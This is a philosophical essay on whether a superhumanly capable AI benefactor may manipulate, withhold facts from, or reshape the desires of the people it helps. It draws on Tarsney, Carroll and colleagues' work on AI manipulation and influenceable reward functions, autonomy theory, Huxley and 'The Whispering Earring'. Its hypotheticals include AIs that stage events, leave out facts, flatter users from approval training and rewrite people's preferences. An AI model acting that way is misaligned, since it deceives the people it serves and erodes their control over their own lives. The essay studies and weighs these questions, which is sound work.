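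An AI can influence someone by arranging events in her life as well as by talking to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes tampering with a person's psychology from changing her situation, a line it describes as hard to draw. In *Othello*, Iago only drops a handkerchief where it will be found, but he does it to make Othello believe his wife is unfaithful. An AI that finds a woman a job that suits her changes her situation without interfering with her judgement. But if it stages a meeting with a future friend so that she will think fate brought them together, it arranges events to give her a false belief, as Iago did, though with kinder intentions.

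### What she would choose if she knew more

Tarsney wants a standard that regulators and developers could apply to AI systems without first deciding whether such systems have intentions. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think about it.

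Suppose Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that the job will end within two years, but would say 40% if she had all the information and a free weekend to think. A message that lowers her estimate to 10% or frightens her into saying 70% is deceptive, because it leaves her 30 points from the better-informed figure instead of 20. A message that raises her estimate to 50% overshoots but is not deceptive, because it leaves her only 10 points away. The short message about the job is manipulative if it leads her to accept an offer that she would otherwise have refused, and that she would still think she should refuse with all the information and time to think.

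Tarsney deliberately appeals to Ines's own better-informed judgement, not an expert's view of what is good for her. If the standard were what is really good for people, an AI could meet it while misleading them for their own benefit. Leaving the verdict to others also risks contempt for the person concerned. The encyclopedia's entry reports Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists suspected manipulation wherever people poorer than themselves made choices the economists would not have made.

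A large competence gap also causes trouble for Tarsney's standard. Somebody has to present all that information in some order, and Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well. Suppose Ines would accept the job if she spent the weekend learning about the pay first, but refuse it if she learned about the funding first. Then there is no single choice that she would endorse when well informed, and an AI that knew this could lead her to either one and claim to have met the standard.

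The standard also counts only information available to humanity as a whole, such as information on the public internet. The most important fact about the offer may be the AI's own forecast that Ines will quarrel with her sister if they see each other every day. No public record contains that forecast, so the AI could withhold it without leading her away from anything she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.

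Finally, Tarsney judges a statement by its effect, not by how it produces that effect. If Ines would accept the job on reflection, an AI that plays on her loneliness to get her to accept it doesn't manipulate her in his sense. That is defensible as a rule for regulators, who can't inspect every motive, but it leaves open whether a good result excuses the method.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

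*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses AI manipulation along four dimensions instead of offering a definition, and explains why each dimension is hard to specify precisely.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. A chatbot trained on human approval has an incentive to win approval by any means that work, which may include sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. But useful systems need such incentives too. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and an AI that aims at happiness has an incentive to change how people feel, whether it does so honestly or not. Carroll and colleagues add that a system which can easily influence people will often have an incentive to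 do it, so the more capable the AI, the less we can infer from an incentive about its methods.

On one account, a system intends some behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. One possible test counts an action as intended, roughly, if the system had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its goals better. An AI that always picks the best of 1,956 messages would pass this test whenever it spoke, even when it was only being tactful. Looking inside the system might not help either. It may use concepts unlike ours, in which case its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone's mind.

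Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. The second claim fits badly with an advert that you dislike but fall for anyway, since nobody has forced you to do anything. The first depends on how much a person has to know. If Ines need only know that the AI picks its words to please her, telling her so once, when they first meet, could make everything it says afterwards count as persuasion. If she must understand why a particular order works on her, she may never be able to, and then all its influence is covert.

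The most natural test is whether the AI in the puzzle harms anyone, but this is also the test it would pass most easily. On one definition that the paper considers, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. A skilled benefactor leaves people better off, at least by a hedonist's measure. Applying the definition also means judging what would have happened otherwise, which is hard because people's moods, beliefs and preferences change even when nobody manipulates them. Once an AI has arranged a woman's life for ten years, nobody knows what she would have been like without it.

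### Manipulation that harms nobody

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It says it is plausible that Irving does nothing wrong on balance, but also that it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her. If so, the manipulation counts against what he did even though Tonya benefits.

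Kantians can explain why. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo holds that the manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons and uses it for ends she hasn't chosen. He applies this to kind manipulators too. If I manipulate you into achieving something you want, I have made your happiness my end, but I haven't treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This fairly describes the AI in the puzzle, which aims at the woman's contentment whether or not she has made that her own aim.

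This view is less plausible if it allows only cold argument, since friends properly appeal to each other's feelings all the time. Renzo avoids that result by saying that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to the reasons they have. So his objection to manipulation doesn't apply to the tactful AI, which leaves Ines as able to weigh the offer as before.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will see no obvious objection to manipulation that makes someone happier and leaves nobody worse off. Manipulators usually want something for themselves, and their victims often find out and feel betrayed. A general dislike of manipulation is therefore useful, but on this view it is a mistake to apply it where neither is true. Some philosophers who don't argue from consequences also think manipulation's bad reputation is undeserved. Sarah Buss points out that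 its targets still make their own choices, and that courtship would hardly be possible without it. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use small manipulations to put one another at ease.

Saying that pleasant manipulation "harms nobody" assumes a disputed view of harm. On an objective list theory that includes autonomy, manipulation can make a life worse however pleasant it feels, and on Parfit's Success Theory it is bad for anyone who wants not to be manipulated. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "process harm" for what is wrong with the way an influence works, and holds that deception always involves process harm because it bypasses a person's rational decision-making. A hedonist will reply that this isn't a harm unless somebody ends up feeling worse.

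The Kantians seem to be right about Irving. Many people would still wish he had been honest even if they knew Tonya would never find out, and the consequentialist has to treat that wish as a habit left over from cases where lying is riskier. But the wrong may be small. Few people would blame someone for exaggerating how good a party would be to get a shy friend out of the house. They would mind much more if he managed his friend like this every day, and an AI that arranges someone's whole life would do it all the time.

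### Could the AI say anything at all?

If manipulation is wrong even when it is kind, a superhuman AI may seem unable to speak without doing wrong. It knows in advance how anything it says will make Ines feel, so in choosing its words it also chooses her mood. Even if it must tell her all six facts, it still has to choose one of 720 possible orders. Saying nothing would also have effects it could predict.

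Doctors face a mild version of this problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, and even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that deliberately choosing a framing can't be manipulative, since some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into somebody in a crowded subway carriage but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

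Jones does nothing wrong by boarding the train although he knows he will bump into people, because the bumping isn't why he boards. In the same way, an AI can foresee how Ines will feel without choosing its words for that reason. It could order the facts by how much they matter to what she has said she cares about, or it could shuffle them. After shuffling them, it would know how she would react, but it wouldn't have picked the order to get that reaction. If it has first made sure that she will understand the offer, it can also choose a kind order. Carroll and colleagues similarly resist counting all intentional influence as manipulation, partly because people can meaningfully ask for influence, as when someone wants a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics.

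So a ban on manipulation would still let the AI speak, but would forbid it to search for the most pleasing message without regard to what the listener ends up understanding. Ines would have to know how the AI chose its message to check whether it had obeyed the ban. Reading the message wouldn't be enough, because an AI that shuffled the facts might send her the same one as an AI that searched for the order that would make her happiest.

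### If everything were disclosed

This suggests asking of any attempt to make someone happy whether the influence would still work, and be welcome, if it were fully disclosed.

The test needs both halves because people can understand an influence, and still be moved by it, without welcoming it. Adverts and nagging often work on people who know what is going on, which is why Tarsney doesn't make covertness part of his definition, but few people welcome them. A novel usually passes both halves. Readers who learn how the writer made them love the child may well cry again on a second reading, and they may admire the writer more. The tactful AI could tell Ines that it put her sister last so that she would sleep better, and she would probably thank it. The AI that left out the funding can't explain what it did without telling her about the funding, which would stop the message from working.

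Hardly anyone thinks surprise parties are wrong, even though telling the guest would spoil the surprise. They look like an exception, but someone who likes surprises can agree to them in advance without knowing the date. A person could likewise let an AI surprise her with good news, as long as she knew what sort of thing she was agreeing to.

Disclosure is harder to trust when the benefactor is far cleverer, because the disclosure itself can be chosen to please. There are many true ways to describe how the AI chose its words, and it can predict which description Ines will like best. So that people don't have to rely on the AI's own account, Tarsney suggests that AI-generated text should carry a record of the model, the instructions it received and its unedited output, and that separate AI systems should add any missing context. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* explores an interface that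 discloses an AI's manipulative tactics to the person talking to it. Tarsney thinks the defending systems would have an advantage even over more powerful ones, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. But he concedes that a hostile AI might need to deceive people only once or twice.

Even a complete and honest record of the AI's influence may not settle whether that influence is welcome. After ten years in the AI's care, a woman might read the whole record and say she is delighted with everything the AI did. But her approval is weaker evidence if the AI also taught her to enjoy being managed.

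## When the benefactor also shapes what the recipient wants

Nadia plays the fiddle in a touring band and wishes more people came to hear it. A benefactor could make her happy by finding the band an audience. It could also change Nadia so that she stopped caring about audiences and loved a quiet job keeping the accounts of a boatyard in her home town. Either way, she would end up with what she wants. Most people would approve of finding the audience, but many would be horrified by changing Nadia to love the boatyard job. Yet the boatyard job may be much easier to arrange, because there is a vacancy, whereas audiences are scarce and other bands want them too.

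### The fox and the grapes

People sometimes reshape their own wants. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox to introduce adaptive preferences, which are desires that people form or alter to fit what they can get. He was criticising the utilitarian idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. On this view, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss if he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his opinion is a poor defence of keeping them from him. The foreword to a later edition adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything would satisfy them, and the aim of satisfying them would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

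La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. He has a point, since Stoics and Buddhists have long advised people to want less. But a Buddhist who gives up wanting grapes knows what she is doing and needn't believe anything false about them. The fox doesn't notice what changes his desire, and he ends up with a mistaken view of the grapes. If Nadia decides after ten years of half-empty bars that she has had enough of touring, she might resemble either of them. If a benefactor secretly makes the decision for her, she is like the fox in not noticing what changed her desire, even if she has no false beliefs about boatyards.

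LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster's idea concerns only how desires change and assumes no objective account of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people whose lives go badly by an objective standard but who are content anyway. Someone who has been poor and overworked since childhood may learn to enjoy small mercies and wish for nothing more. A government that measured welfare by satisfaction would conclude that she needed little help. Unlike the fox, she may never have wanted more. A girl who grows up where no woman can read may never form the wish to read, so she has no wish to give up. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She thinks governments should ask what people are able to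 do and be.

Many people find this insulting to the poor women it is supposed to help, because it seems to treat them as dupes whose opinions about their own lives don't count. The critic may have failed to understand a different way of living well. *The Complexities of Adaptive Preferences in Post-compulsory Education* warns that orthodox ideas of human flourishing can lead people to see adaptive preferences where there are none. A school-leaver who turns down university may have given up on learning, or she may prefer to learn cabinet-making. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, Bruckner (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes them from the irrational ones.

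The objection is a good argument against overriding people's desires, but it doesn't show that their contentment excuses whoever limited their options. We can respect a woman's wish to stay in her village and still blame the people who kept her out of school. Bruckner's proposal also works much better for people who adapt by themselves, like the fox, than for Nadia. They can often step back and ask whether they were right to adapt, but a benefactor who has changed what Nadia wants may also have changed how she appraises it.

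### People designed to be content

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that deliberately shapes what its citizens want. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and limit the oxygen given to future Epsilons, the lowest caste, so that they will be too stupid to mind dull work. Nurses give Delta babies electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers. Beta children hear recordings in their sleep about how glad they are to be Betas. Nearly everyone grows up happy and wants only what the state provides.

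The fox in the fable comes to despise the grapes he can't reach, but nobody put them out of reach for that purpose. In Huxley's Brave New World, the authorities deliberately shape what people want as well as deciding what they can have. They also stunt people's minds, which an objective list theorist can condemn without considering where anyone's desires came from. To see whether designing someone's desires is objectionable in itself, it helps to imagine a state that does so but leaves everyone's abilities intact.

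C. S. Lewis considered something like this in *The Abolition of Man*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in an essay on shaping the values of the future. Lewis imagined that science would one day let a few people, the "conditioners", decide what all later generations would value. He contrasted them with older teachers, such as a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he takes to be the truth, as grown birds teach young ones to fly. If he only finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". Lewis thought such shaping would be tyranny unless an objective morality bound both teacher and pupil.

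Carlsmith replies that if there is no such morality, Lewis's argument counts against every parent as well as the conditioners, since whatever the Roman father teaches will come from his own will. Lewis doesn't say what a father in that position should do. Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis fails to distinguish creating someone who will have certain values from changing the values of someone who already exists. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will care only about paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty. Choosing Bob overrides nobody's values, but if Alice already exists and you break into her house at night to make her more like Bob, you override hers. Bob is also no less free because you foresaw what he would choose. If you learned that some powerful being had created you because you would come to want what you now want, you would be just as able to leave your job as before.

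This distinction counts against Nadia's benefactor, because Nadia already exists and loves music. But it is too lenient to settle every case. It doesn't count against Huxley's technicians, because they start before birth, when an Epsilon has no values to override. Carlsmith accepts that someone could be a tyrant without overriding anybody's values, for instance a dictator who filled the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

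Part of Lewis's contrast holds even without his belief in objective morality. Nadia's grandmother, who taught her the fiddle, thought music was worth loving. The benefactor makes Nadia love bookkeeping because the boatyard has a vacancy, and would have made her love gutting fish if the boatyard had needed that instead. It may be very fond of her, but it chose what she would love without considering whether it was worth loving.

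### Whether a desire is one's own

One might object that Nadia's love of bookkeeping isn't really hers. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a desire is someone's own, mostly to explain autonomy or moral responsibility rather than welfare. But on Sumner's view of welfare, for example, it also matters whether the standards by which a person judges her life are her own.

Harry Frankfurt tests whether a desire is a person's own by asking whether the person wants to be moved by it. According to notes from Pomona College, his 1971 paper describes an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The addict can say that the force moving him is not his own, whereas someone who is happy to be moved by a desire makes it his own by approving of it. Frankfurt later held that if a person wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits with the rest of his mind, then for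 his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

Taylor Cyr describes a popular objection, that a manipulated person can pass Frankfurt's test. If brainwashers convinced someone that a terrible crime was the best thing to do, he might commit it wholeheartedly. The problem is worse when a benefactor aims at contentment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt came to understand approval as satisfaction with one's motives, meaning the absence of "restlessness or resistance". A benefactor who succeeded in making Nadia contented would have removed any restlessness about bookkeeping, and she would pass Frankfurt's test as a result.

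John Christman therefore looked at how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) sets out the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. So we should tell Nadia how she came to love the boatyard and see whether she rejects what was done. This is a better test than Frankfurt's, because many people who are happy with a desire would be appalled to learn where they got it.

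Christman admits two remaining problems in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele. What someone would have done if she had reflected may depend on irrelevant accidents, such as her mood. People can also love a result but hate how they got it, as someone might love playing the piano but hate the methods of a crotchety old teacher. A skilled benefactor creates a further problem, because it can make Nadia approve of how she was changed as well. If she were told everything, she might say that she was wasting her life in bars and is grateful that somebody stepped in. She could reflect for a month and reason perfectly well, without being drugged, confused or deceiving herself, but she would be reasoning from values that the benefactor gave her.

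Christman could reply that planted values inhibit proper reflection. But then we need a way to tell which values are planted in the objectionable sense, which is what the test was meant to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes a similar complaint about historical accounts in general, that it is very hard to say which kinds of reasoning undermine self-government without relying on the idea of self-government being explained. Asking whether the person approves of her approval doesn't help either, since a manipulator could have produced that too, and so on without end.

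Alfred Mele's cases describe the worrying history more directly. In Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which someone has given her overnight without her consent. If she acts on them the next morning, it is tempting to say that she isn't responsible, however wholeheartedly she acts. Mele thinks that people in such cases are not responsible for what they do if, roughly,

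1. their old values, which they had held for years, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
2. they were responsible for having those old values;
3. recent manipulation, to which they didn't consent and for which they weren't responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values;
4. the new values leave them unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values that the manipulators also supplied.

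A benefactor who turned Nadia into a contented bookkeeper overnight might well meet these conditions. One who took ten years to do it wouldn't, because the change would be neither sudden nor recent. Huxley's Deltas don't meet them either, since they never had other values. Mele claims only that people who meet all four conditions aren't responsible, so he isn't committed to saying that slow reshaping is harmless. But his conditions don't settle the cases we most need to decide.

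Mele has a good reason to be cautious about history. He imagines Athena, an adult created by magic with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he thinks, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, although she has no past. So perhaps people can be responsible without the right kind of history, as long as they don't have the wrong kind. Some secret implants don't seem to count as the wrong kind either. Mele's character Phil, a generous man, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change that belief overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Few readers would say that he deserves no credit. He already cared about other people, whereas Nadia's benefactor replaced what she cared about most.

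Giving the earlier self a veto would avoid relying on approval that the benefactor manufactured, but it would also rule out much of the best education. Before anyone interfered, Nadia would have refused to become someone who loves bookkeeping, and the benefactor can't have produced that refusal. But a boy brought up to despise foreigners might just as firmly refuse an education that would lead him to marry one, and plenty of fifteen-year-olds would be dismayed by the tastes they will have as adults. Very young children, as Carlsmith observes, may not have a settled outlook to consult, so somebody has to help form one.

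### Two sets of desires, each pleased with itself

A small example shows how hard it is to choose between the earlier self and the later one. Suppose we score how much Nadia wants each life, and she starts with a 6 for a year with the band and a 2 for a year at the boatyard. If the benefactor reshaped her desires, the band would score 3 and the boatyard 10. She stays with the band if the benefactor leaves her alone and goes to the boatyard if it reshapes her, so either way she gets the life she then prefers. A strict hedonist would ignore these scores, because they measure how much she wants each life, not how pleasant it feels.

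*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies choices like this one. In its models, an AI's actions can change both what happens to a person and how she rates things. In one case, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this beforehand but want more of it afterwards. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. The table applies the rules to Nadia over three years, assuming that she spends her first year at the boatyard with her old desires and that she wouldn't change if left alone.

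| Rule for judging the three years | Leave her with the band | Reshape her for the boatyard | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the desires she has in each year | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 | Reshape |
| By the desires she ends up with | 18 | 30 | Reshape |
| By the desires she started with | 18 | 6 | Leave |
| By the desires she would have had if left alone | 18 | 6 | Leave |
| By her desires in each year, but without influencing them | 18 | Ruled out | Leave |
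| By her present desires, looking one year ahead | 6 | 2 | Leave |
| By whichever desires are the correct ones | 18 or 9 | 6 or 30 | Depends which are correct |
| Act only if neither set of desires prefers inaction | 18 by the old, 9 by the new | 6 by the old, 30 by the new | Leave |

One plausible rule judges each year by the desires she has at the time, since she is the one living through it. Under this rule, the totals tie at 12 over two years, and the boatyard scores higher over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that follows this rule and plans far enough ahead will always make a single permanent change to someone's desires if the change would make her average rating high enough. They argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time come close to following this rule. Judging by her final desires is even more permissive, because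 it ignores her dislike of the first year.

Under most of the other rules, the benefactor should leave Nadia alone, but each rule has a drawback. If she had started out with the desires that favour the boatyard and later drifted back towards music, a benefactor judging by her starting desires would have to push her back to the boatyard. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Judging by what she would have wanted if left alone avoids this, but it gives up on helping her to want better things than she would have come to want anyway. Looking only a year ahead protects her here because the first year is unpleasant, but it wouldn't protect her from a change that felt good at once and did its damage later, as clickbait does. Refusing to influence her desires at all would rule out most teaching.

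Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule themselves. It permits influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of desires the person could come to have. If Nadia had valued the boatyard at 7 instead of 2 under her old desires, it would have been better than doing nothing under both sets, and the benefactor could go ahead. This is probably the safest of the eight rules, but in many cases it allows only inaction. It would forbid the boy's education if his old self would have rated marriage to a foreigner below staying as he was.

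Adding the two sets of ratings together as a compromise lets the benefactor decide the result. The band gets 6 + 3 = 9 and the boatyard gets 2 + 10 = 12, but the benefactor chose the 10 and could as easily have made it 100. Parfit's proposal to count only preferences about one's life as a whole doesn't help either. It handled the case of the man with the addictive drug because his victim still wanted a life without addiction, but Nadia's new preference for the boatyard is about her whole life.

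The numbers also leave out what each life involves, which can matter. Suppose Nadia would drink heavily with the band and stay sober at the boatyard. All the figures could be the same, yet reshaping her would seem much kinder. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples and conclude that the mathematical structure may not always be enough to identify the right rule. They add that their model gives people no direct way to rate being changed. Nadia might expect to enjoy the boatyard but hate the idea of somebody making her enjoy it, or she might ask a benefactor to help her stop wanting a drink, and the ratings of the two lives would record neither attitude.

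### What parents do

A defender of the benefactor will say that other people shape everyone's desires. Nadia loves the fiddle because her grandmother played it in the kitchen, and nobody thinks her grandmother wronged her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* rejects the idea that autonomous people must create their desires from nothing, since then nobody would be autonomous, and requires only that they can assess their desires critically. So perhaps the benefactor is doing what families and cultures have always done, only more skilfully.

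What a benefactor intends matters a great deal to whether we should blame or thank him, but it seems to matter much less to whether the resulting desire belongs to the person who has it. If Nadia's grandmother played in the kitchen in order to make her a fiddler, Nadia's love of music would hardly be any less her own. Unplanned influences can also be terrible, as when customs that nobody designed teach girls to expect nothing. Carlsmith similarly sees no reason to think that values are always better when blind natural forces have shaped them.

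Precision seems more important. Lewis was glad that Plato and Locke lacked the power to carry out their plans for educating the young exactly. Nadia's grandmother had to compete with a sister who found folk music ridiculous, teachers who wanted Nadia to study chemistry, and later an opinionated drummer. These people gave Nadia other views to weigh against her grandmother's lessons. A benefactor who could predict her perfectly might give her both the desire and every consideration she might later use to judge it. But a clumsy cult can do much the same by cutting its members off from everyone else, and a very precise teacher might use her skill to make her pupils better at finding fault with her. So precision is dangerous mainly because it lets one agent replace everyone else who would influence a person.

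Reversibility has some appeal too, but a switch that restored Nadia's old desires would protect her from lasting harm only if she wanted to use it. Someone who loves her new life has no more reason to press the switch than a happily married man has to take a pill that would make him want to be single again. Nor is a change wrong just because it is hard to reverse, since learning to read is hard to reverse and nobody counts that against schools. An automatic switch would be more useful. If it restored Nadia's old desires for a month every year, left her memory of the boatyard intact, and she chose to go back each time, her approval would count for much more than if she had never left.

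Consent and the means of influence also matter, as Carlsmith says. He is happy for other people to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by altering his brain directly, even if both would have the same effect. Someone who hears an argument can usually weigh it against her other beliefs, and can walk away. If Nadia asked for help with her drinking and knew what the help involved, her request came from desires the benefactor hadn't yet influenced.

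Her old self is one source of judgement that the benefactor didn't create, but its disapproval needn't settle the matter. She might also judge her new life after a year among people whom the benefactor neither chose nor coached. Children have no earlier outlook to appeal to, but most of them grow up among enough different people to form a view of their parents' lessons in time. Huxley's Betas have much less chance of this, because the same authorities trained everyone they are likely to meet. John, the character who rejects their world most fiercely, grew up on a reservation outside it. His verdict isn't final, since his childhood was miserable and he got many of his ideas from an old volume of Shakespeare, but the state didn't shape it. A contented Beta's praise for the state tells us much less, because it shows that she approves but not whether she would approve from a standpoint that her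 benefactor did not create.

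## How much help leaves a person in charge of their own life

A benefactor could tell someone only the truth, leave her desires unchanged, and still help her so much that she hardly ran her own life any more. "The Whispering Earring", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, is about this kind of help (*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, 2012).

### The earring

A topaz earring lies at the bottom of a treasure vault. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If she keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion. Whenever she has a decision to make, it tells her what will make her happiest. The advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than anything she would have thought of herself. It will tell her to do her job badly and go home to bed if that would make her happiest. An old book gives the histories of 274 wearers, and in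 those histories wearers always regretted disobeying the advice and never regretted following it.

At first the earring advises only on major decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it also tells her when to go to sleep and what to have for breakfast. Eventually it speaks in hisses and clicks for single muscle movements, and she follows them by reflex. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. When a sage called Kadmi Rachumion investigates, the priests who prepare the dead for burial admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the parts of the brain most involved in thought, have wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have swollen. He puts the earring on, talks to it for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to lock it up where nobody can reach it.

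Most readers conclude that the wearers lost their agency, meaning their ability to make decisions and act on them, and that their success doesn't make up for it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that somebody is living a rich and much-loved life, so "who the heck cares *who*"? Alexander asked in reply whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived about the same life as they would have, only better. He asked for a selfish answer, ignoring whether the worm might give more effectively to charity.

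The worm is a good reply to someone who thinks it makes no difference to me who lives my life. If I die and a worm takes over, my children may be much better off, but I won't be. It is a poor reply to someone who thinks the wearers survive, as *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* argued in 2026. The wearers go on leading coherent human lives, and a wasted neocortex can't be producing their plans and memories. The earring must therefore be producing them, and perhaps it has gradually copied the wearer's mind. In Greg Egan's science fiction, jewels implanted in people's heads learn to imitate their brains and later replace them. If Parfit was right that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the wearer may have lost only some brain tissue. The essay's author says the stimulants he takes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder make him a version of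 himself he fully identifies with, and he thinks the earring might do the same.

This reading is doubtful because a copy of the wearer would make the wearer's decisions, whereas the earring always makes better ones. The essay's author would call the result the same person, but more competent. But someone made more competent by stimulants still works out for himself what to do. The earring is more like a chess program that tells a player every move. Another of Alexander's commenters remarked that he could play better chess that way, but it would be boring, or cheating, or both. The essay's author also admits that the beloved head of the family might be a perfect counterfeit, with the original person gone. A commenter on the essay raised a worse possibility, that the wearers slowly lose consciousness. In that case even a hedonist would see nothing good in their lives, since nobody would be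 there to enjoy them.

The oddest part of the story is the earring's first piece of advice, which is to take it off. The essay treats this as something like informed consent: the earring knows that many people would regard what follows as death, so it warns them. Both sides tend to miss a simpler implication. Since the earring is always right and always recommends what will make the wearer happiest, anyone who keeps it on will be less happy than she would have been without it, however well she does. She has also disobeyed it once, and the book records nobody who disobeyed without regret. Read literally, the story is about people who end up with less freedom and less happiness, rather than exchanging one for the other, so a hedonist could also tell them to take the earring off.

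### The earring without the brain damage

To find out whether agency matters in itself, we have to change the story. Suppose that the earring gives no warning and leaves the brain healthy, and that its wearers are happier than they would have been without it.

One commenter on the story complained that the brain damage makes the earring too easy to reject. He imagined Consequence Glasses instead. Through them, dishonest salesmen look dishonest, people who would be good partners for you look more beautiful than anyone else, people who suggest bad career moves have annoying voices, and salad tastes amazing. A knob sets their strength from 0, which leaves your perception unchanged, to 1. At 0.1, the glasses only protect you from the tricks you are most vulnerable to. You can turn them down or take them off whenever you like, and it never feels as if anyone else is in charge.

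At a low setting, the glasses do what experience does. An experienced buyer of used cars can also see that a car is bad before she can say why. At the highest setting, the wearer would choose the right husband because the glasses made him glow, and the right job because they gave it a pleasant voice. She would need no judgement to do this. Her brain would be undamaged, but what she thought about husbands or jobs would have very little effect on which one she got.

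The same thing is wrong with the healthy earring. When it tells a wearer to become a soldier, she can still consider whether she wants to and refuse. Once it directs her muscles, her opinions have no effect on what she does. If she decided to say good morning and the earring only moved her lips, she would be about as free as she would be without it, since, as the 2026 essay observes, nobody consciously works out which muscles to contract to pronounce a word. The problem is that the earring also decides what she says, whom she says it to, and whether she marries him.

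So the objection holds even if the earring causes no brain damage, at least for anyone who, like Hooker, counts autonomy as part of welfare. A strict hedonist, however, will prefer such an earring to ordinary life.

It also follows that a person could use the earring without losing much. One commenter planned to keep using his own judgement by wearing it only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for. Another wanted to know whether wearers learned to make better decisions or stopped learning, and would have considered an earring that taught her something. A good maths teacher helps in that way, because students learn to solve problems themselves, which they don't do by copying answers from the back of the book.

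An adviser can say almost nothing to help with some goals. Another commenter pointed out that someone who wants to solve a sudoku normally wants to do the thinking herself. If the earring whispered the numbers, she would fill in the grid without getting what she wanted. An adviser who understood this would keep quiet, and the commenter wondered whether that was why the earring begins by asking people to take it off.

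### Two hundred and fifty dollars

The earring takes over a person's decisions. Help can also let her make every decision herself but ensure that her decisions change nothing. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* names two dangers in help from much stronger agents. The help can be so strong that whether things turn out well for her no longer depends on what she chooses. She can also come to think it so reliable that she stops trying.

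The second danger is that people who expect to be helped may never become capable of much. This happens to some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, because they have no pressing reason to develop their abilities, although others turn out fine. Since the damage comes from expecting help, a benefactor might consider hiding the help. Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

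Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with money. An AI wants someone we can call Leila to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. On one view she made 99.975% of the money, but on another her work made no difference to how much she has, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had foreseen her doing nothing. A different AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 on top of whatever she earns. That is four thousand times as much help, but he thinks it interferes with her less. The table shows why, with two levels of earnings added to his.

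| What Leila earns | Her total if the AI makes up the difference to $1,000,000 | Her total if the AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
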